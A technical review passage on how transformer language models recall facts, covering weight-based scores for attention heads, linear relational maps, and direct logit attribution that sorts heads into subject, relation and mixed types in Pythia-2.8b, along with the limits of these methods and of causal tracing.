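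This is the same kind of addition that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for Pythia-2.8b. It is guaranteed to work here because Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an answer, which rules out cases like Cristiano Ronaldo and Spain.

In the second construction, the heads copy the subject and relation vectors to the last position and add them together, and the MLP maps each sum to its answer. The heads store no facts, but they still need enough capacity to pick the right tokens out of the noise.

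Nichani and colleagues then trained models of many shapes on the task. The number of facts a model could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to its total parameter count. On a set of 1,024 facts, accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent when they shrank the MLP and enlarged the attention layer, or did the reverse, provided the attention layer did not become too small.

Knowing that a model has learned a fact therefore doesn't help much in finding which part stores it. Even when attention stores the facts, a single fact can be split across heads, with the link from France to Paris in one head and the link from "capital" to Paris in another. The first construction also limits the length of each head's list but not its contents, so a single head's list could include France, the Colosseum and "currency".

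Training can also produce the two kinds of link at different times. Nichani and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the model with many more subjects than relations, the links from relations to answers develop first. For a while, the model answers a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country. So a network can develop something like a relation head before it stores any facts about particular subjects.

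These results come from a one-layer model with random, fixed embeddings, and Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models store facts this way. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) takes the second arrangement further by storing the facts in a specially constructed MLP, so researchers can edit them by swapping the whole MLP for another. This worked almost perfectly when they changed up to 10 per cent of the facts. A transformer block can therefore keep its facts in one replaceable part, but the researchers put them there, and an ordinary language model won't necessarily store its facts the same way.

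### Reading relations from a head's weights

If a head's OV circuit stores pairs such as "France" and "Paris", it should be possible to find them without running any text. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva do this by turning each head into a large table. If $e_s$ is the embedding of token $s$ and $w_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, the table's entry is

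$$T_{st} = w_t \cdot W_O W_V\, e_s.$$

This is roughly how much the head would raise the score of $t$ if it attended only to $s$. Elhelo and Geva then take a list of pairs that express a relation, such as countries and their capitals. The head's score for the relation is the share of pairs in which the right answer is among the top $k$ entries in its row:

$$\phi_R = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{\text{number of pairs for relation } R}.$$

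$k$ is 10 for most relations, or 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15 per cent. GPT-2 xl has 43 usable pairs of countries and capitals, so a head needs only seven correct capitals to qualify. This threshold is generous, but the model's best head for capitals scores 98 per cent.

More heads passed the threshold than chance would explain. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones of similar size, five of the 1,200 in GPT-2 xl passed, compared with 250 of the trained matrices. No random matrices passed in the other five models.

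Testing random matrices does not rule out copying as an explanation, however. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" are probably similar before any head acts, so a head that only copied "France" might also put "Paris" in its top ten. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads that copy names also passed the test for capitals and languages. Part of a link between a country and its capital could also come from the model's first MLP, which Elhelo and Geva applied to the embeddings before most heads in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. One way to check would be to apply the same test to a matrix that only copies.

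### How many relations one head covers

Elhelo and Geva's figures for heads that cover more than one category leave out heads that implement several relations within one category. A head for both capitals and languages is left out, for example, because both relations belong to the knowledge category. The counts for individual relations better show how many relations each head implements. In GPT-2 xl, they add up to 435 for at most 250 heads, an average of at least 1.7 per head, not counting relations that a head suppresses. Some of these relations overlap, such as copying words and copying names, so the average number of unrelated functions is lower.

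The list of 20 relations is also short. To look for others, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose vectors each head amplifies most, listed the five tokens the head promotes most for each of those 30, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia-6.9B. One head in Pythia-6.9B links historical figures to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943 and "Napoleon" to 1800. Another links "weeks" to "months" and "months" to "year".

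For 80 per cent of a sample, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o described a pattern that the reviewers could not see, so the figure of 62 per cent is probably too high. A single description of 30 tokens is also likely to miss a head's smaller functions.

Researchers have also used singular value decomposition to look for several functions in one QK or OV matrix, according to the survey of earlier work in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). This method writes the matrix as a sum of parts, each with one reading direction and one writing direction. The reading directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions.

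Stored facts need not meet that condition. The matrix for the three landmarks has only two such parts. The first reads along the Eiffel Tower's key and writes a mixture of all three countries. The second separates the Colosseum from the Taj Mahal by raising Italy and lowering India. Neither part is one of the facts we stored. The decomposition describes the matrix exactly, but its parts may not be the functions the model learned.

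Heads with the same label can also carry different information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares the OV circuits of heads that attend to the previous token and finds that they read and write in largely separate sets of directions. Since one head can read only a limited number of directions, a model may need several heads to copy everything at a position. Elhelo and Geva's scores do not show whether the 60 capital heads in GPT-2 xl are duplicates or carry different information.

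### Removing the heads that the weights identify

Elhelo and Geva tested whether the models use these heads by setting their outputs to zero at the last position of a prompt. They removed more and more heads in order of score, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The results for prompts such as "The capital of France is" were clear in all five models they tested.

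| Model | Heads scoring at least 15% on capitals | Heads removed | Accuracy: intact model | Accuracy: top-scoring heads removed | Accuracy: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 60 | 38 | 88% | 0% | 86% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 26 | 45 | 97% | 0% | 96% |
| Pythia-12B | 31 | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 19 | 89% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26 | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |

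This is good evidence that the heads with high scores matter as a group for naming capitals, but it is little evidence about any one of them, because the researchers removed between 19 and 118 heads at a time. In four of the five models, they removed more heads than had passed the 15 per cent threshold.

The test is also weak evidence of specificity. Removing the capital heads of Pythia-12B left accuracy on two other tasks at about 90 per cent. But Elhelo and Geva used a task as a control only if fewer than 15 per cent of the removed heads also implemented that task's relation. This rule makes sense for checking that the damage was not general, but it excludes the tasks most likely to share heads with capitals. For the language heads of Pythia-6.9B, no task met both this condition and a second one requiring similar accuracy, so there was no control.

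For some relations, the model did not need the heads identified from its weights. Removing 154 heads for pronouns from Llama-3.1-70B left its accuracy on pronouns at 98 per cent. Removing 54 heads for translation into Spanish from Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy from 94 to 97 per cent. The model may have other ways to do these tasks, or the heads may do something else on these prompts.

### What a head could do and what it does

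A head may store a link in its OV circuit but never attend to the relevant token when the link is needed. For example, head 8.11 in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88 when the score is calculated from its weights. Elhelo and Geva also calculated the score from the head's output on two kinds of prompt. It was 0.23 when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 0.92 when the prompt gave examples of names being repeated and ended with a new name to repeat. The weights were the same in both cases, but how strongly a head attends to the name can change with the context.

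Across all heads, the scores from weights usually agree well with what the heads write. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.85 whether the heads attended normally or only to the country. For a word's last letter, it fell from 0.67 when the heads attended only to the word to 0.36 when they attended normally. The correlations in Pythia and GPT-2 xl often fell further. These figures come from short prompts that mention the subject at the end, so they do not measure how often a head uses a stored link in ordinary text.

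The table also misses functions that depend on a token's position or on a whole phrase, such as an idiom, because it contains only pairs of single tokens. It assumes that a head reads something like a token's embedding, but heads in later layers read vectors that earlier layers have changed considerably. Applying the OV circuit to enriched subject vectors tests these heads on something closer to their actual input, but requires running the model. Elhelo and Geva found that their scores worked about as well for subjects made of several tokens in most cases, which suggests that the difference between embeddings and actual inputs is often manageable in the middle and upper layers. They found few heads with a recognisable function in early layers.

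### A linear map for the whole model

A relation can also have a simple description that does not involve individual heads. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the vector $s$ at the subject's last token in an early or middle layer and the final vector $o$ from which the model predicts the answer. They asked whether one matrix and one constant vector per relation could replace everything the model does in between:

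$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

$W_r$ is the average, over eight example subjects, of how small changes in $s$ change $o$. It was not trained to give the right answers. The number $\beta$ corrects for the average underestimating the size of these changes. Each map was judged by its faithfulness, meaning how often it gave the same first token as the full model for new subjects.

Of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J, almost half had a faithfulness above 60 per cent. The results varied widely even among facts that seem similar.

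| Relation in GPT-J | Faithfulness of the linear map | Success in changing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Person to sport | 76% | 94% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% |

The last column comes from a causal test. Hernandez and colleagues used the map in reverse to calculate how to change the subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer, such as another country's capital. These changes worked more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers. They often worked even for landmarks, where the map's predictions were usually wrong.

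GPT-J can name the chief executives of many companies, so the low score for that relation does not mean the facts are missing. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with very many possible answers, such as people's names, may need a more complex process spread over several layers.

A map that works well may also reflect the subject's vector more than the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in the newer model OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5 per cent for capitals to 7.5 per cent for fathers. They used the neutral prompt "… is known for" to estimate what the model was likely to output about each subject. Linear maps tended to be more faithful for relations whose answers ranked higher in this estimate, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. They found the same association in six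 other models.

If Paris is already prominent in the vector for France, a simple map can extract it without much help from a mechanism specific to capitals. The correlation does not prove that prominence is the cause, and Rohweder and colleagues found clear exceptions. The map for universities did better than expected, partly because the measure counts only the first token of an answer. For 54 of the 91 people in that set, the model's first token was "University", so a map could match it without identifying the university.

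Even a perfectly accurate map would not show which heads extract a fact. In GPT-J, the map for capitals starts from the subject's vector after layer 3, so it combines the effects of every later head and MLP that the vector can influence. The same $W_r$ could result if one head extracted all the capitals, if dozens of heads each contributed a little, or if an MLP looked up the capital and a head copied the result.

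## Attributing answers to subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

A linear map can reproduce a model's step from "France" to "Paris", but it combines the effects of every head and MLP involved. Direct logit attribution measures each component's own contribution to the score for "Paris". Chughtai and colleagues used it on short factual prompts to identify which heads of Pythia-2.8b support the right answer, and whether those heads extract it from the subject or from the words of the question. They were originally looking for attention superposition, but found several kinds of component that support the answer separately, with contributions that add up.

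### Splitting a head's contribution by source

Take a head's contribution to the logit of a token $t$ at the last position of the prompt, $i$. The part that comes from source position $j$ is

$$c_j(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,A_{ij}\; w_t \cdot W_O W_V\,\tilde{x}_j .$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $w_t$ is the unembedding row for $t$, and $\tilde{x}_j$ is the normalised vector the head reads at position $j$. The final LayerNorm divides the vector at the last position by $\sigma_i$. The method holds $A_{ij}$ and $\sigma_i$ fixed at their values from a normal run of the model.

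For the right answer $a$, let $D_{\text{subject}}$ be the sum of $c_j(a)$ over the subject tokens and $D_{\text{relation}}$ the sum over the relation tokens. Chughtai and colleagues average each sum over all prompts with the same relation, then divide:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean } D_{\text{subject}}}{\text{mean } D_{\text{relation}}}.$$

If $\rho$ is above 10, the head is a subject head for that relation. If it is below 1/10, the head is a relation head. Any other head is a mixed head.

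The definition depends on what a head contributes, not where it attends. A head could attend equally to "Jordan" and "sport" but get nearly all of its output from one of them. The two measures mostly agree in these prompts, where subject heads attend mainly to the subject, relation heads to the relation, and mixed heads to both.

Chughtai and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand because existing datasets did not suit the method. They needed prompts with a single right answer, which ruled out "The Eiffel Tower is in", where both "Paris" and "France" are right. They chose answers whose first token is usually enough to identify them. They also tried to avoid synonyms, such as "football" and "soccer", and answers that the model could copy from the subject's name. They kept a prompt only if the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, and it usually came first. Each relation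 has six to 15 subjects. The paper reports 106 prompts in total, but its subject counts for the ten relations add up to 93.

### A worked example

Head 15 in layer 22 (L22H15) is a mixed head for "plays the sport of". On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it adds 1.427 to the logit of "basketball", of which 0.397 comes from the subject tokens, 1.026 from the relation tokens and 0.004 from the prefix.

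Through this head, the relation tokens alone add slightly more to "games" (1.082) than to "basketball". But the rest of the prompt adds only about 0.27 to "games", for a total of 1.354, so the subject's contribution puts "basketball" ahead. If the answer depended on this head alone, "basketball" would be only about 8 per cent more likely than "games".

The balance between the two sources varies widely from prompt to prompt, even for the same head. The ratios in this table are for single prompts, whereas the definition uses averages.

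| Head | Subject | Right answer | From subject | From relation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H15 | Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 0.39 |
| L22H15 | Mike Trout | baseball | 0.522 | 0.603 | 0.87 |
| L22H15 | Tom Brady | football | 0.893 | 0.561 | 1.6 |
| L17H30 | Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.233 | 0.550 | 0.42 |
| L26H8 | Colosseum | Italy | 0.963 | 0.109 | 8.8 |
| L26H8 | Eiffel Tower | France | 1.815 | 0.086 | 21 |

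L22H15 is well inside the mixed range for all three athletes, but L26H8 is a less clear case. Chughtai and colleagues classify L26H8 as mixed, although around nine-tenths or more of its support for the answer comes from the subject on both the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. On the Eiffel Tower prompt alone, it would be a subject head. On the Colosseum prompt it just misses the cut-off of 10, but a cut-off of 5 would make it a subject head there too. They call the boundaries "somewhat arbitrary" and defend the distinction between subject heads and relation heads more firmly than the limits of the mixed group.

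The label also holds only for the relation used to calculate it. A question about a different relation changes the relation tokens and the right answer, so it changes both parts of the ratio. L22H15 gets much of its support for "basketball" from the words "plays the sport of". A prompt about which country Jordan comes from would not contain those words, and any support the head still gave to a sport would not count towards the right answer.

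Even within one relation, a head may promote the correct answer for only some subjects. L26H8 promotes "Italy" for the Colosseum and "France" for the Eiffel Tower, but for the Taj Mahal, "India" ranks around 22,600th among tokens by the head's contribution. The top token there is "Paris", with a weak contribution of 0.208.

### Why subject heads misfire

The question comes after the subject, so it cannot affect the vector at "Jordan" or the output a head's OV circuit computes from that vector. The question can change only the attention weight, which scales that output.

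Chughtai and colleagues used this to list what each subject head would write for a subject if it attended fully to the subject's last token. The table gives some of the tokens that received a probability above 1 per cent from one head's output alone. A dash means no token did.

| Subject | L21H9 (subject head for sport) | L22H17 (subject head for sport) | L17H2 (subject head for country) |
|---|---|---|---|
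| Michael Jordan | basketball, shooting | basketball, NBA | USA, American, Chicago |
| Roger Federer | tennis | court, final, serve | Switzerland, Swiss |
| Stephen Hawking | – | – | England, London |
| The Colosseum | fight | – | Italy, Rome |

Subject heads act on almost any factual prompt about a suitable subject. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still noticeably raises the score of "basketball". The researchers call this misfiring. It would explain why true but irrelevant facts, such as Hawking's CBE when the question is about his university, rank fairly high among the model's predictions. Misfiring usually does little harm, because the components that respond to "country" raise the scores of countries without raising the score of "basketball" by a similar amount.

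L22H17 attends strongly to "Jordan" whatever the question. It attends less to athletes from other sports, and "basketball" is the only sport it extracts. L17H2, by contrast, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. This is the kind of selection Geva and colleagues proposed, in which the relation helps determine what the model extracts. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and concluded that this mechanism was relatively unimportant in their data. It may matter more in newer models. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found that the relation changes which heads read the subject, and that these heads are important for the answer.

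Popovič and Färber (2026) later used the split by source token for another purpose. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, they trained simple classifiers to recognise the relation in a sentence from what the heads contribute just before the answer. They tested four models with one to eight billion parameters, and the classifiers chose among five relations. The classifiers were right about 90 per cent of the time when given each head's full contribution, but only about 65 per cent of the time when given just the part that each head read from the subject's last token.

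That fall in accuracy is consistent with subject heads reading much the same information whatever the question. But the classifier still does better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so the subject's contribution carries some information about the relation. Part of this may come from the subjects themselves, because a question about a spouse has a person as its subject and a question about a river's mouth has a river. The classifier's success also shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

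Chughtai and colleagues think subject heads may partly explain the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to give A when asked about B. A head that reads the enriched vector for A and writes the token for B works in only one direction. Training on "A is B" would strengthen this mapping without creating one from B to A. They call their evidence for this indirect and suggestive.

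### Relation heads and MLPs supply the category

A relation head boosts many possible answers at once, and its output depends little on the subject in the prompt. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the most important relation head boosts "territory", "territories" and "countries" the most. "France" comes 11th, just behind "Netherlands" and a few general words such as "province". For the question about England's capital, "London" comes eighth, after "city", "metropolitan" and "urban".

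If a head adds 3 to the logit of every country, each country's odds against any non-country token become about 20 times better. This greatly helps the model favour countries over the rest of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but it doesn't help the model choose between Italy and Spain, because the odds between any two countries stay the same.

Researchers can easily overlook this contribution. In the sentence about John and Mary at the store, earlier work measured the model's preference for "Mary" by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". A head that adds 1 to every name's logit scores zero on this measure, even if the model would not predict a name without it. Chughtai and colleagues consider the choice between names valid to study, but point out that this measure leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

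One test of whether relation heads carry information about the subject used pairs of prompts with the same relation and different subjects. It replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads on one prompt with their outputs on the other. If these heads carried information about Jordan's sport, this should have made "basketball" less likely. For "plays the sport of", performance did not fall on average. For "is in the country of", the right answer's probability did not fall either, but the model's preference for it over the other subject's country fell slightly.

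This is better evidence than the attribution figures, because the later layers could respond to the swapped outputs. But it covers only the five strongest heads, and Chughtai and colleagues say that relation heads are only "mostly" independent of the subject.

The MLPs at the last position have a similar effect. For the Eiffel Tower, their combined output most strongly boosts "Niger" and "Burk", the first piece of "Burkina Faso", followed by "Georgia". For Jordan's sport, it boosts wrestling, squash and skiing. It also boosts the right answer somewhat, but that answer often ranks low among these tokens. For some relations, the MLPs also have effects that depend on the subject, which the researchers did not try to explain.

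### How the contributions add up

Chughtai and colleagues call a model's answer additive when it meets three conditions. Several components each directly raise the right answer's logit. These components favour different sets of tokens, which excludes a model that merely has two copies of the same head. The sets overlap on the right answer, though no component has to rank it first.

They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, which is positive, so the model answers "yes". It answers "no" for 8 and 9, which each score −0.5, and for 7, which scores −1.5. Neither component can identify multiples of 6 alone, but their sum with the bias can, so the model doesn't need to memorise them.

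"Summing Up the Facts" speculates that language models add separate contributions from the subject and the relation because several short circuits are easier to learn than one longer circuit that first reads the question and then selects the matching fact. It also suggests that small errors do little harm after the softmax, because a wrong answer supported by only the subject or only the relation ends up much less probable than the correct one.

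One of several ways to estimate the importance of each kind of component is to classify the ten heads that contributed most to each prompt. On average, 37 per cent of these were subject heads, 33 per cent relation heads and 30 per cent mixed heads, but the proportions vary widely between relations. The top ten heads for "plays the sport of" comprise two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while those for "is in the country of" comprise four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

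Subject heads contributed 18 per cent of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. These figures exclude several components that lowered the logit, so they are shares of the support for the answer and not a full account of how the model reaches it. Subject heads are the most common type among the top ten but contribute the least in total, which suggests that a typical subject head contributes fairly little.

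They also removed each kind of component's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the loss rose. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They left each component's output available to later layers, because later components can partly compensate for a head that is missing altogether.

| Relation | Normal loss | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
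|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |
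| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

For "is in the country of", removing the relation heads' direct contributions raises the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1. This is like the probability of the right country falling from 60 per cent to less than 2 per cent. The percentages look larger where the normal loss is low, so the columns are easier to compare within a row than between rows.

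Removing each of the four kinds of component causes the largest increase in loss for at least one relation, which is good evidence that none of them is redundant across the whole dataset. But Chughtai and colleagues go too far in saying that removing any one of them does significant harm in every case. Removing the subject heads raises the loss for sports only from 0.68 to 0.79, and removing the relation heads raises the loss for macronutrients from 1.60 to 1.77. The small effect for sports makes sense if the seven mixed heads among the top ten already supply much of the information the model needs about the athlete.

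The table is also less independent of the attribution figures than it looks, because it reports the effect of removing the same terms that direct logit attribution counts. Removing a kind of component with large positive terms was therefore bound to do harm. Each removal also covers a whole group, so the table gives little evidence about any one head in the group.

In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, Chughtai and colleagues describe four distinct and independent mechanisms. But they also describe a mixed head as making separate contributions from the subject and the relation. It may be simpler to think of heads and MLPs as supplying different proportions of two kinds of contribution: facts about the subject and possible answers to the question.

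### A mixed head need not be polysemantic

A head can be mixed without being polysemantic, because it may do one job with information from two places in the prompt. The reverse is also possible, since a head that reads from only one place may still do unrelated jobs on other text.

L17H30 is mixed for "plays the sport of", but it seems to promote a single topic from both the subject and the relation. Its strongest tokens from each are words such as "players", "player" and "games", and Chughtai and colleagues describe its category as players and things that can be played. On the Jordan prompt, it adds 1.716 to "players" and only 0.782 to "basketball", which ranks 35th.

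For questions about sport, L21H9 is a subject head, since its support for the answer comes almost entirely from the athlete's name. But on 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, the tokens it favoured most strongly included "beer", "coffee", "stock" and "guns" as well as "tennis" and "soccer". For the physicist Niels Bohr, it produces "energies". The researchers summarise its categories as hedonism, wealth, sport and violence, which seem too varied to describe a single function. Tests using only athletes would have missed this variety and suggested that the head specialised in sport.

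L22H15 is harder to judge. Its strongest tokens across CounterFact include "football" and "tennis" but also "television", "radio" and "payment", and the researchers assign it to communication and sports. Televised sport could cover many of these tokens, but not "payment". The head may therefore be both mixed and polysemantic, though we can't tell from the tokens alone whether it has two separate mechanisms or one broad one.

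L13H31 is a relation head for both sports and countries. If it deals with places, as has been suggested, it is monosemantic but still not specific to either relation. Finding it in a search for country heads would not justify calling it a country head. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a later study of the related problem of how facts mentioned in the prompt distract a model from the right answer, reports similar sharing. Its searches for the heads behind different relations returned lists that looked different at first but repeatedly included a common group.

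Chughtai and colleagues use "polysemantic" more loosely, for heads whose categories do not match the facts about a subject or the answers to a relation. L17H30 would qualify, because "players" is not a sport. Such a mismatch shows that the researcher's relation is not the head's natural category, but showing that the head does unrelated things takes more evidence.

### Errors from normalisation

Direct logit attribution treats the final LayerNorm as a fixed divisor, but the divisor depends on the whole vector, including the head's own output. Removing the head would change it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters. If $r$ is the final vector and $c$ is the component's output, they compare

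$$\text{direct effect} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r - c) \quad\text{with}\quad \text{attribution} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_{\text{fixed}}(c).$$

Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two was 49 per cent of the average size of the direct effect (confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent). In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero, as it must be when the last step is linear.

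A small change in the divisor can cause a large error because it rescales the whole logit, not just the head's part. Suppose a head adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, and removing the head would make the divisor 1 per cent smaller. The remaining 14.7 would become about 14.85, so the head's direct effect is only 0.15, half the attributed 0.3.

This is a serious problem for exact figures such as 1.427, but probably a smaller one for the three labels. On a given prompt, the subject's and relation's contributions have the same divisor, which cancels out of their ratio. The labels could still change if researchers based them on true direct effects, because removing one contribution may affect the divisor more than removing the other.

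*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later one. It reports that projecting components' outputs onto the vocabulary gave much the same results as removing their direct paths, except in size. Researchers can therefore often use projection, the simpler method, to find which tokens a component favours, but using it to compare the strength of two components is riskier.

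### Outputs that later heads erase

Attribution also assumes that whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a counterexample in a four-layer model, where six of the eight heads in layer 2 remove about 90 per cent of what head L0H2 writes in layer 0. Stopping those six heads from reading L0H2's output prevented most of the removal, which shows that they were responding to it.

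The output of L0H2 happens to point towards certain tokens, including "bottom". On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", attribution therefore credits L0H2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 pieces of unrelated text, the apparent support for "bottom" remained, so the head could not have been using the prompt to work out the answer. The same replacement sharply changed the apparent support from four other heads with high attribution, as expected if they were using the prompt.

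Removing direct paths, as in the loss table, would not expose this error. If one head adds 1 to a logit and a later head cancels it by adding −1, deleting the first term leaves the −1 in place. The loss then rises even though the two heads together had no effect.

The results for Pythia-2.8b's subject heads are fairly safe from this problem, because those heads favour basketball for Jordan and tennis for Federer, whereas L0H2 favours the same tokens whatever the text. Most of the named heads are also in the upper half of the model, where fewer later layers can erase what they write. The result for a relation head such as L13H31 is less secure, because the head is further from the end and is supposed to write much the same thing for every subject. A useful check would be to replace its output with what it writes for an unrelated question and see whether the model's support for countries falls.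 Janiak and colleagues recommend this kind of test, along with prompts that have a variety of right answers.

### Information that has already moved

Direct attribution at the last position gives no credit to a head that only passes information to another component, and it can make the receiving head look like the source. The clearest example is head L26H6 in Pythia-6.9b, a larger model from the same family. It reads almost entirely from the relation tokens, so it counts as a relation head for "plays the sport of". But it favours "basketball" when the subject is Michael Jordan and "soccer" when it is David Beckham, which a relation head should not be able to do.

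Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the athlete to the position of "sport". When they blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject, L26H6 went back to favouring the same set of sports for every athlete. It was still the most important relation head on many of these prompts. It seems to supply sports in general, and also to pass on a particular sport when one has already reached the position it reads.

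The same thing happens to some extent in Pythia-2.8b. The researchers stopped every relation token except the last from attending to the subject, then checked the right answer's rank among the tokens that mixed heads favour from the relation. For L23H22 and the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to 16th. For L22H15 and Tom Brady, "football" fell from first to tenth, but for the same head and Michael Jordan, "basketball" rose from second to first.

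Over 18 combinations of head and prompt, the average fall was 167 places. Nearly all of it came from L26H8 on the Taj Mahal prompt, where "India" already ranked below 22,000th. The median fall was two places, so information about the subject reaches the relation tokens in this model but usually makes little difference to these rankings.

### How far the results extend

The dataset limits all these findings. The questions about country, continent and city appear to use the same seven landmarks, and several athletes appear under more than one relation, so the ten relations are not independent tests. The subjects listed for "is in the city of" include the Sydney Opera House, although the researchers wanted to avoid answers that the model could copy from the subject's name. They also focused on common words such as sports and countries, for which individual heads give clearer results. They report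 that contributions still add up for less common answers, but that single heads often favour those answers less strongly.

Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, using the prompts about sports and countries, so the types are unlikely to be peculiar to one model. This does not establish the proportions in which the types occur, and they do not claim to have found every mechanism involved in recall. After examining head L26H6, they expected larger models to use more sophisticated circuits. If information about the subject moves around more freely in such models, the token that a head attends to will be a poorer guide to the information about the subject available to the head.

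## Blocking and replacing activations during recall

Direct logit attribution describes a normal run of the model, so researchers using it can mistake a head that passes a fact along for the head that found it. They can avoid this by changing activations inside the model and measuring the effect on the answer. Most such experiments on factual recall change whole layers or token positions, so they are much better at showing where subject information affects the answer than at showing which heads are responsible.

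### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method compares three runs:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
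- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model then usually gets the answer wrong.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved activation back, and let the rest of the model continue from there.

If restoring a single vector brings "Seattle" back, that vector must carry information about the Space Needle that later layers can use. The effect of the noise and the effect of the restoration are both differences in the probability of the right answer $a$:

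$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(a) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(a), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(a) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(a).$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

Restoring activations had large effects at two sites. The late site, at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, was expected, because the model's answer is computed from the activations there. The early site, at the subject's last token in the middle layers, was a new finding. Restoring MLP outputs at the early site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention had the larger effect at the last token of the prompt.

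Meng and colleagues then tested whether the effect of vectors at the early site depends on the MLPs above them. They again restored a vector at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. They found no such pattern when they froze attention instead. This suggests that the middle MLPs make the representation of the name more useful, and that vectors from higher layers have already been through this step. Meng and colleagues propose that these MLPs recall memorised properties of the subject, which attention in the upper layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

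Causal tracing can miss relation heads because it adds noise only to the subject. A head that raises the score of every city regardless of the subject has the same output in all three runs, so restoring that output changes nothing, even if the model could not answer without it. The method also treats each attention layer as a whole, so the results at the late site don't show which heads do the copying.

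### Attention knockout and the three stages

Geva and colleagues tested the movement of information more directly by preventing the last position from attending to chosen tokens. The intervention, attention knockout, adds a mask to the attention scores before the softmax. If $N$ is the last position and $s_{Nj}$ is a head's score for source position $j$, then

$$A_{Nj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\,(s_{Nj} + M_{Nj}), \qquad M_{Nj} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ is blocked,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

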